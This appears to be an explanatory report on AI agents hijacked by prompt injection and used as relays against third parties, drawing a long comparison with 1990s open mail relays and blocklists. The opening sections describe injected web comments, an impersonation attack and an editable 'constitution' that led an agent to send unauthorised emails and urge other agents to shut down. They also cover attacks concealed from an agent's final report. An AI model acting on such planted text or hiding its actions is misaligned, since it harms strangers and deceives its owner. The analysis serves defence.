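# Hijacked AI agents as relays for attacks on third parties

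## What does it mean for an agent to become a relay?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse, send messages, run code or use accounts on someone's behalf. Agents read web pages, emails and files written by strangers, and an attacker can sometimes word such a text so as to take control of the agent that reads it. The attack may harm the person who runs the agent, for instance by making it hand over their private files, or it may harm people who have never heard of the agent. In the second case, the agent is a relay. It carries out the attacker's actions, which appear to come from the agent's owner.

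Suppose a bookseller asks her assistant to compare the delivery terms of three wholesalers. A stranger has left a comment on one wholesaler's page telling any AI assistant that reads it to look up the members of a nearby chess club and send each an insulting message. The assistant follows the comment's instructions and sends forty insults from the bookshop's mail account, then gives the bookseller a good comparison of the delivery terms.

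Four parties are involved. The attacker wrote the comment. The bookseller is the owner, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and whose accounts, machine or money it uses. The model provider is the company that runs the model behind the agent and can see or refuse the agent's requests. The chess players are third parties, meaning people an agent harms who are neither its owner nor the attacker steering it.

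| Party | What they see | What they pay | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Little, unless the victims complain in public | The effort of writing one comment | Future attacks, by deleting the comment |
| Owner | The comparison of delivery terms, and the sent folder if she looks | Fees for the model's work, and perhaps the good name of her account | The agent itself, once she knows |
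| Model provider | The text going into the model and the commands coming out, unless the model runs on the owner's own machine | Very little | Single requests, or the customer's access |
| Third party | An insult from a local bookshop | Time and distress | Further mail from that one address |

The chess players suffer most of the harm and have the least power over it. They can block the shop's address, but they cannot reach the agent or tell from the message that a web page prompted it. The bookseller could quickly stop the messages by cutting off the agent's access to her mail, if she had a reason to. The provider can see the planted comment but must guess from text alone whether the bookseller wanted the messages sent. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) advises fitting security guidance to the layers that each actor directly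 controls, but the chess players control none of them.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) produced something close to this in a laboratory. In *Agents of Chaos*, they gave a handful of agents their own email accounts, chat access and command lines, and twenty researchers tried to break them over two weeks. In a trial after the two weeks, a researcher changed her display name to that of an agent's owner, opened a new private channel with the agent and falsely reported an emergency in which a named man was trying to harm the owner. She told the agent to tell as many people as it could. It emailed the defamatory story to its whole contact list, and within minutes other participants were asking her about the message. The agent also tried to post the story on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and failed only because of an unrelated suspension.

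That attack worked by impersonation. In another trial, a researcher persuaded the same agent to keep in its memory a link to a "constitution", a document of rules that the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added "holidays" on which the agent was to behave in particular ways. The agent complied, sending emails that its owner had not authorised and trying to talk other agents into shutting down. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked. In both trials the agent was hijacked, meaning that it carried out a stranger's instructions without its owner's consent. The conditions favoured the attackers because the agents had no restrictions on their tools. Agents in the same study also refused other requests, including one for help with forging email. The study therefore shows that agents can be hijacked but does not measure how often this happens.

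### The confused deputy

Definitions of an agent vary, but relaying depends on the agent's tools. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools for discretionary actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps track of its state over many turns and carries out plans. A chatbot without tools can mislead the person reading its answer but cannot contact anyone else.

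The comment under the wholesaler's page is a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model marks one part of that text as instructions and another as information. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application, and the model may treat that line like any other instruction.

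Computer scientists have long called this situation the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, on the machines of a company called Tymshare. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive some of its output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were also stored in that directory. One customer named the billing file as the output file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

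The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to keep the two apart. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would have had to supply a token for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing file.

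David C doubts that such a complete remedy exists for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". He therefore advises assuming the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent can operate. For the bookseller, that means assuming a stranger can use her mail account.

Tymshare lost its own billing records, so it had every reason to repair the compiler. The bookseller, by contrast, loses nothing at the moment her agent messages the chess players. The agent also misuses a much more ordinary power than the compiler did, since every mail account can write to strangers, and none of her permission settings marks the chess players as off limits.

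### What the attacker gains, and who bears the cost

The attacker could have insulted the chess club from a throwaway account, but going through the bookseller hides where the messages came from. Her account sent them, so nothing in them is forged, and anyone who traces them will reach her. Tracing them further, to the attacker, depends on a comment on somebody else's website, which the attacker may have deleted by then.

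A relay also lets the attacker exploit other people's trust in the agent's owner. People who delete a stranger's link will open one from a colleague they are about to meet. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes experiments in which the agency's staff planted instructions telling an agent in a simulated office to email everyone its user had a meeting with. Each email was personal and contained a link supposedly to the meeting notes, but an attacker could have linked to anything. The staff frequently got the agent to follow this and other malicious instructions. The model they tested came out in October 2024, so its failure rate is of historical interest only, but the design of the attack is still relevant.

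The attacker also gets work done that the agent's owner pays for. Unlike a mail server, which passes on what it receives, an agent can look up the recipients and write a separate message to each of them. The attacker does not need to know who the owner is. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that planted generic instructions in material about a product and left each user's agent to find personal reasons why that user should choose it. Simulated users then authorised the product far more often, by an average of 77 percentage points in the most affected of three test environments. This was not a relay, because the attack steered the agent's own user, but an agent that can tailor a sales pitch to its owner from generic instructions can presumably tailor a fraudulent email to its owner's colleagues in the same way.

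Owners may not notice any of this. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) observe that users tend to look only at an agent's final response. They ran a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent do harm without leaving any sign of it in that response, and participants succeeded thousands of times against 13 leading models. Victims' complaints might not reach the owner either. The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues answered routine email by themselves, so the agent could well see an angry reply to the bookshop before the bookseller does.

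When a decision harms people who had no part in it, economists call that harm an externality. The bookseller decides which agent to run, what it may do unsupervised and how much to spend on safeguards, but some of the harm from those decisions falls on the chess players. She may also suffer if her mail company suspends her account or her customers hear about the insults. But these consequences reach her late, if at all, and may bear no relation to the harm done.

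Much of the security guidance for agents overlooks third-party victims. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists sending email in the user's name as one aim of an attacker targeting an email assistant, but refers throughout that list to the "victim user". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) does mention phishing messages to the user's friends. Under its rule, an unsupervised agent should combine at most two of three properties: reading untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating outside. The rule permits, for example, a research assistant that reads the open web, fills out forms and sends large numbers of requests to arbitrary addresses, but has no access to private data.

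That assistant is safe for its owner but would still work as a relay. Soon after the rule appeared, Simon Willison (2025) raised the general objection in *New prompt injection papers* that untrusted input combined with the ability to act can do harm even when there is nothing private to steal. Meta does list the spread of spam among the threats its rule doesn't cover. NIST comes closer to addressing third parties in its request for information, where it asks how developers manage an agent's interactions with people who aren't using it directly.

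### Hijacked, misused and misbehaving agents

When a bookseller's agent sends a chess player an insult, three different causes look the same to the player. A stranger may have hijacked the agent, the bookseller may have told it to send insults, or a fault in the model may have made it send them without anyone asking. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, written for an early browsing agent, names all three possibilities: malicious instructions on websites, harmful tasks requested by the user, and mistakes that are hard to reverse.

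Researchers mostly study these cases separately. Chu leaves misuse by humans to a separate literature. NIST asked for comments on prompt injection and on uncompromised models that behave badly, but told respondents to leave out the use of agents for cyberattacks. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, covers harm under innocent instructions. Its tasks involve everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions, and the danger is apparent only when two harmless facts are considered together. An agent that orders lunch for a guest and overlooks the guest's allergy harms a third party even though no attacker is involved.

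The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suspending the bookseller's account stops the right person if she is the culprit. If a stranger hijacked her agent, the suspension punishes a victim and leaves the comment in place for the next assistant to read. If the model is at fault, whoever trained it or set it up has to fix it. The people attacked usually cannot tell which case they are dealing with, and a guilty owner can easily claim to have been hijacked. Only the hijacked agent is a relay, because only in that case is someone other than the account's owner using it to cause harm.

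The internet has had relays of this kind twice before. In the 1990s, spammers sent mail through open relays, servers that forwarded mail from anyone to anyone. When administrators closed or blocked those servers, spammers turned to botnets, large numbers of hijacked computers that one attacker controls remotely. If agents become the third kind of relay, how many of the defenses that worked against the first two would work against them?

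## What closed the open mail relays of the 1990s?

In late 1996 almost any mail server on the internet would forward a message from anyone to anyone. Bernstein (1996), in *Internet host SMTP server survey*, tried to connect to half a million addresses picked at random from a list of 12.8 million. Mail servers answered at 26,070 of them, which implied a total of more than 660,000, and almost all relayed for strangers. Bernstein warned that an attacker could, in less than an hour, tell 2,000 of these servers to send a one-megabyte message to 40,000 machines each.

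Administrators had reasons for leaving their servers open. RIPE, the forum of European network operators, explains in its advice to internet providers that relaying made early email robust, because if one machine had wrong information about where a message should go, another with better information could deliver it. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers and publishes blocklists, writes in its history *The return of the open relays* (2013) that administrators also wanted their users' mail to get out when the local server had broken down. By the late 1990s every server could look up where to deliver mail in the domain name system, the internet's directory of machine names. Hardly anyone needed a stranger's server any more, but the mail programs still relayed messages.

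### Cyber Promotions

Large-scale abuse began around 1997 with an advertising company called Cyber Promotions. It first sent mass mailings from its own servers, and its internet provider was unwilling to disconnect it. When administrators elsewhere began refusing all mail from the company's addresses, Cyber Promotions started sending through other companies' mail servers without permission, changing servers constantly so that nobody could block the next one in advance.

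Relaying also saved spammers most of the work, because a relay given one copy of a message and a long list of recipients would make and deliver all the copies. Spamhaus recounts that the flood often filled the owner's internet connection, so the company could not send or receive its own mail, and that its administrators spent hours cleaning up. Recipients' replies also went to the relay's owner, and *IMC Update for February, 1998* (Hoffman, 1998) mentions companies that lost time and money dealing with them. An owner whose server stops working notices quickly, unlike the bookseller whose agent sends forty insults. Even so, some owners could not easily fix the problem, because their mail software needed an unofficial patch to refuse strangers.

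In May 1997 a Los Angeles judge ruled that Cyber Promotions had trespassed on the computers of EarthLink, a large American internet provider, and barred it from using EarthLink's servers without permission (Benn, 1997, *EarthLink eats spammers for lunch*). EarthLink won a $2 million consent judgment in March 1998 (Internet News, 1998, *EarthLink Wins $2 Million Judgment Against Cyber Promotions*). But other spammers had already copied the method, and few victims were as well placed to sue as EarthLink. A relay owner in Sweden who wanted damages from an American spammer faced an extremely difficult legal process.

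### The relay rule

That Swedish example comes from Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, better known as RFC 2505, which set out how mail software should decide whether to relay. SMTP is the protocol that mail servers use to pass messages to each other. Before the text of a message arrives, the receiving server has four pieces of information: the name the calling machine gives for itself, the sender's address as the caller states it, the recipient's address, and the numerical internet address (IP address) from which the call comes. Lindberg's rule has three steps:

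1. If the recipient is at one of the server's own domains, or at a domain for which it has agreed to take mail, accept the message.
2. Otherwise, if the calling machine is on the server's list of authorised callers, accept the message.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

A university's mail server, for example, accepts a stranger's message to a professor at the first step because the recipient is local. When the professor writes to a colleague abroad, the recipient is not local, but the server accepts the message at the second step because it comes from a computer on the university's network. A spammer who connects from outside and lists ten thousand outside recipients fails both tests.

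The rule ignores the caller's stated name and the stated sender because anyone can type anything there, and spammers often did. A spammer could simply claim to be the professor. The IP address is much harder to fake because the server sends its replies to that address, so a caller who gave a false one would never receive them. Lindberg was more cautious about using the caller's host name, because spammers could tamper with the directory that links names to IP addresses. Spammers have no reason to falsify the recipient's address, because that is where they want the spam to go.

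Old address formats could still get around the first step. A message to "user%elsewhere@university" looks local, but some servers would deliver it to the university and then send it on to "elsewhere". Lindberg therefore told developers to remove this extra routing before applying the test. The decision then depends only on who is connecting and where the message is going, so a spammer cannot change it by rewording the message.

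RIPE also required internet providers to close their own servers to strangers, forbid customers to run open relays, and take any offending machine off the internet until its owner had fixed it.

### How fast the relays closed

The best measurements come from the Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association whose director, Paul Hoffman, tested random samples of 500 mail servers on five occasions. Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, drew the sample from the servers that received mail for subscribers to the consortium's mailing lists. A program then connected to each server in the sample and tried to send a message through it from one consortium address to another.

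| Survey | Refused on hearing the recipient | Accepted the test message | Actually forwarded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 36.4% | 57.6% | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 52.0% | 40.6% | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 71.0% | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 81.4% | 11.0% | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | 90.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

The last column is the relevant one, since some servers accepted a message and then returned or dropped it. In August 2002, sixteen servers accepted the test message but only two forwarded it. With so few, sampling error means the true share could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.4%, but that error is far too small to explain the overall fall. The security firm NTA Monitor separately found a similar fall among the British corporate mail servers it tested, from 91% open in 1997 to 1% in a later year, as LinuxSecurity reported.

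Yet Spamhaus puts the number of active open relays in 2002 at between 200,000 and 250,000. Comparing this with the surveys requires the total number of mail servers. Bernstein (2001), in a later survey with the same title as the first, tried a million random addresses, reached 958 mail servers and estimated that the internet had more than 4 million. On that estimate, Spamhaus' count would be about 5 or 6% of all mail servers, whereas 0.4% would be only 16,000.

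Both figures can be right because they cover different machines. Hoffman tested the official mail servers of organisations whose staff subscribed to lists about internet mail, and these were probably better run than most. Many other computers also ran mail software, although no email address pointed to them. Maex (1998), who worked at a German internet provider, raised this objection within days of the first survey. Maex reported no count but predicted that a university might close its official server and still have hundreds or thousands of open workstations, often run by people who knew little about mail and whose next software update would undo the administrator's repairs. A spammer could use such a workstation just as well as an official server.

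Spamhaus' figure makes sense as a count of the open relays that spammers had found and blocklists had recorded. Spamhaus describes the number as growing through 2001, which cannot be true of all open relays if almost all of the 660,000 servers of 1996 were open. Blocklist records could also go out of date. One provider, Edwards (2004), received a warning in May 2003 about a relay that its owner had closed a year earlier.

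### Closed defaults or refused mail?

There are two main explanations for why the relays closed. Developers changed their mail programs so that new installations refused to relay, and other people's servers refused mail from the owners of open relays.

Sendmail, which ran on 80% of the mail servers in Bernstein's 1996 survey, stopped relaying by default in version 8.9.0, released on 19 May 1998 (Sendmail, *8.9.0 RELEASE NOTES*, 1998). The previous version already had some controls against spam, but they were difficult to configure, according to the release announcement that Metheringham forwarded in *Announcing... Sendmail 8.9* (1998). Owners who still wanted an open relay now had to turn it on. The developers also included an option to relay for anyone whose stated sender address was local, but warned that it "opens a window for spammers".

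New defaults spread slowly. In a February message to a mailing list for developers of the operating system NetBSD, Rupp (1999) pointed out that the older Sendmail 8.8.8 was still open to relaying and that the next NetBSD release must include a newer version. Bernstein (2000) found very few servers running the latest free version of Sendmail, and concluded that most users "simply take what comes with the operating system". Bernstein had written a competing mail program and so was not a neutral observer, but the finding is consistent with Rupp's remark.

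In Hoffman's series, the share of servers that forwarded the test message fell from 51.8% in January 1998 to 36.4% in July. Sendmail's new default was only two months old by then and spread slowly, so most of that drop must have had another cause, such as owners changing their settings by hand after an attack or a complaint.

Refused mail gave owners a strong reason to close their relays. Blocklists, shared lists of sources whose traffic receivers choose to refuse, began to include open relays. Receivers who used these lists rejected all mail from a listed server, including its owner's ordinary business mail. According to Spamhaus, owners learned of the problem when their mail bounced, upgraded or reconfigured their software, and then asked the list to remove them. Individual cases match this. Rupprecht (2000) replied to a NetBSD user who had learned from ORBS, one of the blocklists, that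 a "shiny new" server was an open relay. Adams (2000), who worked at an internet provider, wrote that several customers had closed their relays as soon as the provider told them. The provider's own main server was also listed because it passed on those customers' mail, and the staff found out only when other servers refused mail from it.

Growth in the number of servers also lowered the percentage that were open. Bernstein estimated that there were 660,000 servers in 1996 and nearly 4 million in October 2000. If all the old servers had stayed open and all the new ones had been closed from the start, the open share would have dropped to about 17%. Hoffman measured 6.4% three months later, so owners must also have closed or replaced many old servers, unless the ones Hoffman tested were exceptionally well kept.

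Separating the causes would require records that follow the same servers over several years, with the date of each software upgrade, blocklist entry and closure. If defaults were the main cause, servers would have closed when their owners upgraded, at about the same rate whether or not they were on a blocklist. If refused mail was the main cause, closures would cluster in the days after a listing, even among servers that kept their old software. Hoffman drew a new sample each time and recorded only how servers responded to the test. Bernstein identified the software on each server but did not test whether it relayed.

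Associated Press' *Open Relay Database Ceases As Spammers Evolve* (2006) reported that the Open Relay Database, a blocklist run by Danish volunteers, shut down in December 2006, when few people still relied on it alone. Most other lists devoted to open relays closed too. Open relays did not return in large numbers, which suggests that fear of having mail refused was not all that kept servers closed, although general blocklists such as Spamhaus' still listed relays that spammers used. Most likely, refused mail pushed the owners of existing open relays to close them, while software that had relaying turned off by default stopped new ones from taking their place. Each made the other more effective, since an owner whose mail bounced could solve the problem by installing the current version.

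### Where the spam went

Spam did not fall as the relays closed. Between January 2001 and August 2002, the share of Hoffman's samples that were open relays fell from 6.4% to 0.4%, while the amount of spam a typical user received rose significantly. Hoffman concluded that the amount of spam was unrelated to the number of open relays. That goes too far, because spam might have risen even faster if the relays had stayed open.

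Lindberg had expected this. He wrote in RFC 2505 that even if 99% of servers followed the relay rule from the first day, spammers would find and use the remaining 1%, or connect directly to each recipient's server at a higher cost. One per cent of 4 million servers is 40,000 relays, and spammers needed only a few at a time. Lindberg planned to force spammers to send from their own machines, where administrators could block them and courts could act against them.

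Spammers moved to other machines they could hide behind, first open proxies, which pass on internet connections for anyone, and then, during 2003, botnets of virus-infected computers. The filtering company MessageLabs estimated in June 2003 that 60 to 70% of spam came through hijacked computers acting as open proxies, and *Wanna virus with your spam?* (jeremy, 2011) repeats the estimate. As the MyDoom virus spread in early 2004, Datamation reported that experts largely blamed a surge in spam on such viruses, which had created hundreds of thousands of proxies. According to Spamhaus (2005), spam made up 75% of the email arriving at most internet providers by February 2005, and a growing share of it came through other providers' main mail servers, which are much harder to block.

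This is displacement, in which abuse moves to another route when one closes. The new route also bypassed the methods that had closed the relays. The owner of an infected home computer had never chosen to run a mail server, so a better default in mail software made no difference. The owner also might not have an outgoing mail server whose refusals would reveal the infection. John Levine, a spam expert quoted by the Associated Press, said there were far more of these infected machines than there had ever been open relays.

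Governments joined the campaign against relays late. In January 2004 the FTC (2004), the American consumer protection agency, and 36 other agencies in 26 countries announced letters to tens of thousands of owners of possible open relays and proxies. The letters explained the danger and urged the owners to secure their machines. Warning owners of proxies made sense, but by then spammers had largely stopped using relays. The outdated warning that Edwards received had also come from the FTC, in the year of a similar campaign.

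But spammers never stopped checking for relays. In June 2005, Anderson (2005) argued on the mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, that relay abuse had dropped to almost nothing since 2003. Tony Finch, who had reported 2,000 to 4,000 relay attempts a day on the mail servers he knew, wanted the standard to keep its advice against open relaying. The attempts took spammers very little effort and would succeed whenever somebody made a mistake.

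By 2012, open relays had returned on a small scale because enough people were making mistakes. Spamhaus listed about 4,000 of them in 2012 and 2013, and spammers were finding at least 10 to 20 new ones a day. Some administrators had opened a server on purpose, to run a test or move to new equipment, because they believed nobody attacked open relays any more. Spammers usually found these servers within days, if not hours.

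Most of the new relays, though, belonged to organisations that had added a firewall or spam-filtering device between the internet and a correctly configured mail server for extra security. In one common arrangement, the firewall replaced each connecting machine's IP address with its own internal address. In another, the filtering device accepted messages from outside and passed them all to the mail server over a new connection. Either way, a spammer's message reached the mail server from an address inside the organisation, so it passed the second step of the relay rule as if a member of staff had sent it. Spamhaus recommended applying the rule on whichever machine accepts connections directly from the internet, and never changing the connecting machine's address before the connection reaches it.

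## How do blocklists and sender reputation work, and where do they fail?

A mail server has only a moment to decide whether to accept a stranger's connection, so blocklist lookups must be fast. The first influential list began as a private record in 1997, when the software engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started noting the IP addresses of machines that had sent them spam. Other administrators soon wanted copies. According to Levine's *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010), Rand and Vixie first distributed the list to routers, which dropped all traffic from the listed machines. Many administrators wanted to refuse only the mail, so Rand and Vixie put the list into the domain name system (DNS), which mail servers already consulted. Hundreds of later lists use the same method.

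### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a machine with the address 192.0.2.99 connects to a university's mail server, and the university uses a list called bad.example.com. Under Levine's specification, the lookup goes as follows:

1. The university's server reverses the four numbers of the address and adds the name of the list, which gives 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
2. It looks up that name in the DNS, just as a browser looks up the name of a website.
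3. If the name does not exist, the address is not on the list. If it is on the list, the reply is a dummy address, usually 127.0.0.2.
4. The server can also request a short text stored under the same name, which explains the listing.
5. The server decides what to do. It can refuse the connection and include the explanation in its error message, or it can count the listing as one factor in a score for the message.

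The numbers in the IP address have to be reversed because domain names put the most general part last, while IP addresses put it first. After the reversal, a single wildcard entry can cover all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2. Replies start with 127 because machines use such addresses to reach themselves, so a program that mistakes the reply for a real destination contacts only its own machine.

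Some lists vary the reply to show why an address is listed. For instance, 127.0.0.2 might stand for an open relay, 127.0.0.4 for malicious software and 127.0.0.6 for both. Many mail servers ignore the difference and treat any reply as a listing, so when the domain of an abandoned list expired and its next owner pointed every name under it at a web server, every address on the internet seemed to be listed. Levine therefore advises mail servers to test their lists regularly with two addresses, one that must always be listed and one that never should be.

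### Getting on and off a list

Blocklist operators find IP addresses to list in several ways. Many run spam traps, which are email addresses that no one uses and that have never signed up for anything, so any message arriving there is unsolicited. Recipients also report spam. An operator can test a suspect machine by trying to send a message through it, as Hoffman did in the surveys of open relays. Some lists, such as Spamhaus' Policy Block List, include home broadband addresses that should not be delivering mail directly to other people's servers, even if no one has seen them do it. Such a list can stop the first message from a newly infected home computer.

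Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, say that a list's operator should publish the criteria for listing and removal and keep a record of why each address is listed, but can keep the spam traps secret. Entries should normally expire. An automated list that detects spam quickly can drop entries after a short time, because it will soon relist a machine that is still sending spam. Entries for addresses that belong to known spammers can stay much longer. In Lewis and Sergeant's experience, some automated lists make more errors as the time since the last detection grows, because the owner may have repaired the machine or the address may have passed to somebody else.

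An owner who has fixed the problem can ask for removal. The operator should answer within two days and must do so within seven. Many lists can safely remove any address on request, without question, because they will quickly detect a machine that resumes spamming. Some operators have demanded fees or charitable donations for removal. Lewis and Sergeant forbid this because it comes close to extortion, and they advise administrators not to use such lists. However, they can enforce these rules only by persuading administrators to choose other lists.

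### Where a list gets its power

Anyone with a domain name and a server can publish a blocklist without a license, and Lewis and Sergeant counted more than 700 public lists in 2012. A list blocks mail only if mail servers consult it. Tens of thousands of sites choose to use each popular list, and any of them can drop it, so an operator who lists addresses carelessly risks losing users.

Mail providers that use a blocklist each decide separately to refuse mail from listed servers, but their combined pressure helped to close the open relays. A person in Canada who receives spam through a company's server in Brazil cannot make the company fix it, but thousands of providers using the same list can give the company a reason to do so by refusing its own mail too.

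Relying on a blocklist is also risky because administrators often forget which lists they use. Some operators closing a list have added every internet address to it so that the remaining users would notice. Those users' servers then rejected all incoming mail. Attackers also target blocklists. In August 2003, the firm Osirusoft shut down several lists after weeks of attacks that flooded its servers with traffic.

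### How much do the lists catch?

For *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, Ramachandran and Feamster registered a domain with no real users and recorded the more than 10 million spam messages it received from August 2004 to January 2006. Their server checked each sender against eight blocklists as the message arrived, and about 80% of the spam came from addresses on at least one list. Jung and Sit (2004) had earlier found that 80% of the addresses sending spam were listed, but they checked two months after recording the traffic, by which time more addresses could have been added. Ramachandran and Feamster's figure is therefore a better guide to what a receiver could have refused at the time.

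That estimate is still generous for any single list. On another network, four widely used lists each missed between 35% and 98% of the spam. One of them, SORBS, also had a false positive rate of 10%, so a receiver using it to block mail would have refused about a tenth of the legitimate mail. Ramachandran and Feamster could not measure such errors because their domain received only spam.

They also studied a botnet, using a record of 117,268 addresses of computers infected with the Bobax worm. Only 4,693 of these addresses (4%) ever sent spam to their domain, and more than 65% of those did so just once. Even so, these one-time senders were more likely to be on blocklists than the average spam source, presumably because other receivers had already seen them. A shared list could draw on many receivers' records of a machine that a single receiver, having met it once, would have known almost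 nothing about.

Blocklists did much worse against spammers who took over large blocks of internet addresses for a few minutes, sent their mail and vanished. Only half of those addresses were on any list. This trick accounted for at most 10% of the spam, but it shows how much blocklists depend on each address staying with the same machine for a while.

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues) compared 47 lists of dangerous addresses from December 2017 to July 2018. Most covered attacks other than spam, such as attempts to guess passwords. In four of the six categories, including spam and botnets, more than 97% of the addresses appeared on only one list. Each list may cover a different part of the problem, or many entries may be mistakes. Either way, a receiver who uses only one list misses most of the addresses on the others.

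Some of the entries were certainly mistakes, or at least too disruptive to block. Li and colleagues found addresses used by very popular websites on 21 of the lists. One spam list of around 10,400 new entries contained 1,040 addresses belonging to content delivery networks, companies whose machines each serve pages for many unrelated websites. These checks could catch only obvious errors, so the true number of mistakes is probably higher.

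Paying for a list does not solve these problems. *A different cup of TI* (2020) found little overlap between commercial lists, and the few entries they shared reached the second vendor about a month later on average, far too late for a bot that visits each receiver for two minutes. In interviews, 14 security professionals who used paid lists cared less about coverage than about saving their analysts' time, which may explain why vendors can still sell lists with these gaps.

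Even a good listing may only change what an attacker does with a machine. Dagon, Ramachandran and Feamster reported that botnet operators charged more for "clean" bots, which were not yet on any blocklist, so blocklists evidently made a hijacked computer less valuable to spammers. But Steve Linford, who ran Spamhaus, said in 2004 that the owners of blocklisted botnets sold them to people who used them to flood websites with traffic. In August 2026 Suresh Ramasubramanian said much the same on a mailing list for network operators: when a range of addresses is on an email blocklist, its users turn to other abuse, or send their spam through messaging and social media platforms.

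Jeroen (2026), replying to that message, pointed to Spamhaus' DROP list of address blocks so bad that networks should refuse all traffic from them. This revives the way Rand and Vixie first distributed their list. DROP also helps against spammers who use a block for only a few minutes, because it includes blocks not currently in use. Jeroen called it "a very rough hammer" and suggested that a person approve each new entry before the network acts on it.

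### ORBS and uninvited testing

Alan Brown ran a blocklist called the Open Relay Behavior-modification System (ORBS) from New Zealand. He used a program that tested other people's mail servers without asking, sometimes repeatedly, and some administrators complained that the tests slowed their servers down. Brown listed open relays that had never sent any spam, and servers that he could not test because their owners had blocked his program. Critics said that a list of open relays should contain only machines shown to be open relays.

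Each of these practices had a justification. Spammers were already testing the same servers without permission, and a list that adds servers only after they relay spam does not protect the first victims. If blocking the test kept a server off the list, owners could easily do that instead of closing the relay. But receivers who relied on ORBS could not tell which entries were proven relays, and owners who objected to the tests could not opt out without being punished for it.

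Two New Zealand companies, Xtra and Actrix, sued over their listings. Brown closed ORBS in 2001, citing health and money problems as well as the lawsuits. Others retested the listed servers and published replacement lists. Lewis and Sergeant later wrote that an operator must not test a machine without a specific reason, such as spam or a complaint, and should not retest it automatically more than once a day. They acknowledge that administrators had never agreed on the question. Under their rule, an open relay stays off the lists until somebody abuses it.

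### e360 v. Spamhaus

A listing can ruin a company that depends on sending email. Spamhaus put e360 Insight, a marketing firm in Illinois, on its list of known spammers, and in 2006 the firm sued for defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus, which is based in Britain, first disputed the American court's authority over it and then stopped defending itself. The court entered a default judgment for e360 and awarded it $11,715,000. According to the later trial ruling, *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, $9,250,000 of the award was for business that the firm's owner, David Linhardt, said it could have won from prospective customers, and nobody had challenged that figure.

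Spamhaus then changed its mind and appealed. According to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), the appeals court upheld the default judgment but threw out the damages and the injunction, because Linhardt's statement alone did not establish the losses with reasonable certainty. In later proceedings, e360 claimed $135 million, then $122 million and finally $30 million. The trial judge found most of this evidence unreliable and awarded $27,002, nearly all of it for one month's revenue from three customers.

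In its final decision in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (Hamilton, 2011), the appeals court cut e360's award from $27,000 to three dollars because e360 had shown lost revenue rather than lost profit. Spamhaus (2011) celebrated the decision as a victory. But the courts never decided whether Spamhaus had been entitled to list e360, since its liability rested entirely on its earlier failure to defend itself.

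Hamilton observed that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email"; internet providers did that, using its list. Lewis and Sergeant defend blocklists on the same basis, arguing that an operator merely publishes an opinion and that each receiver is responsible for acting on it. John Gilmore, an internet activist who deliberately ran an open relay, accepted that one person may refuse mail, but argued that millions of people who refuse it together through a shared list are exercising an illegal monopoly. A 2003 Florida lawsuit accused Spamhaus and another list of restraining trade, but the court dismissed it because the plaintiff had no standing to sue, so the case did not settle the question.

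### When innocent senders share the blame

Some operators block innocent senders on purpose. SORBS, a list founded in 2001, sometimes listed a provider's entire network. Its operators argued that some providers did not care about spam and would act only when their other customers suffered. The Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), which took over Rand and Vixie's list, by contrast tried repeatedly to reach the people responsible for an address before listing it. This was fair to owners, but it let spammers and the providers who sheltered them delay a listing for a long time.

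Those customers were not sending spam, could not make the provider act and could not have their own addresses removed while the listing covered the whole network. When receivers block all 256 addresses around a detected spammer, they also cut off a significant share of the legitimate mail servers in that range. Ramachandran and Feamster nevertheless thought that listing ranges might make blocklists more effective, because most spam came from a few regions of the internet. Lewis and Sergeant accept the practice as long as operators disclose it. Disclosure helps administrators choose a list, but it doesn't help a small business whose mail is blocked.

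The same harm can also happen by accident when many people send through one address. An internet provider's outgoing mail server may carry messages for thousands of customers, and a few infected customer computers can get the server blocklisted. In May 2016 the blocklist SORBS listed mail servers of Telstra, Australia's largest internet provider, so receivers that relied on SORBS refused mail from all the customers who sent through those servers.

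A receiver can soften the effect of a listing by using it only as part of a score. It can also ignore the listing, and has a strong reason to when the sender is very large, because its own users would complain about missing mail. Blocklists therefore put the least pressure on the biggest providers, even though spammers gain the most from getting into them.

### From addresses to names

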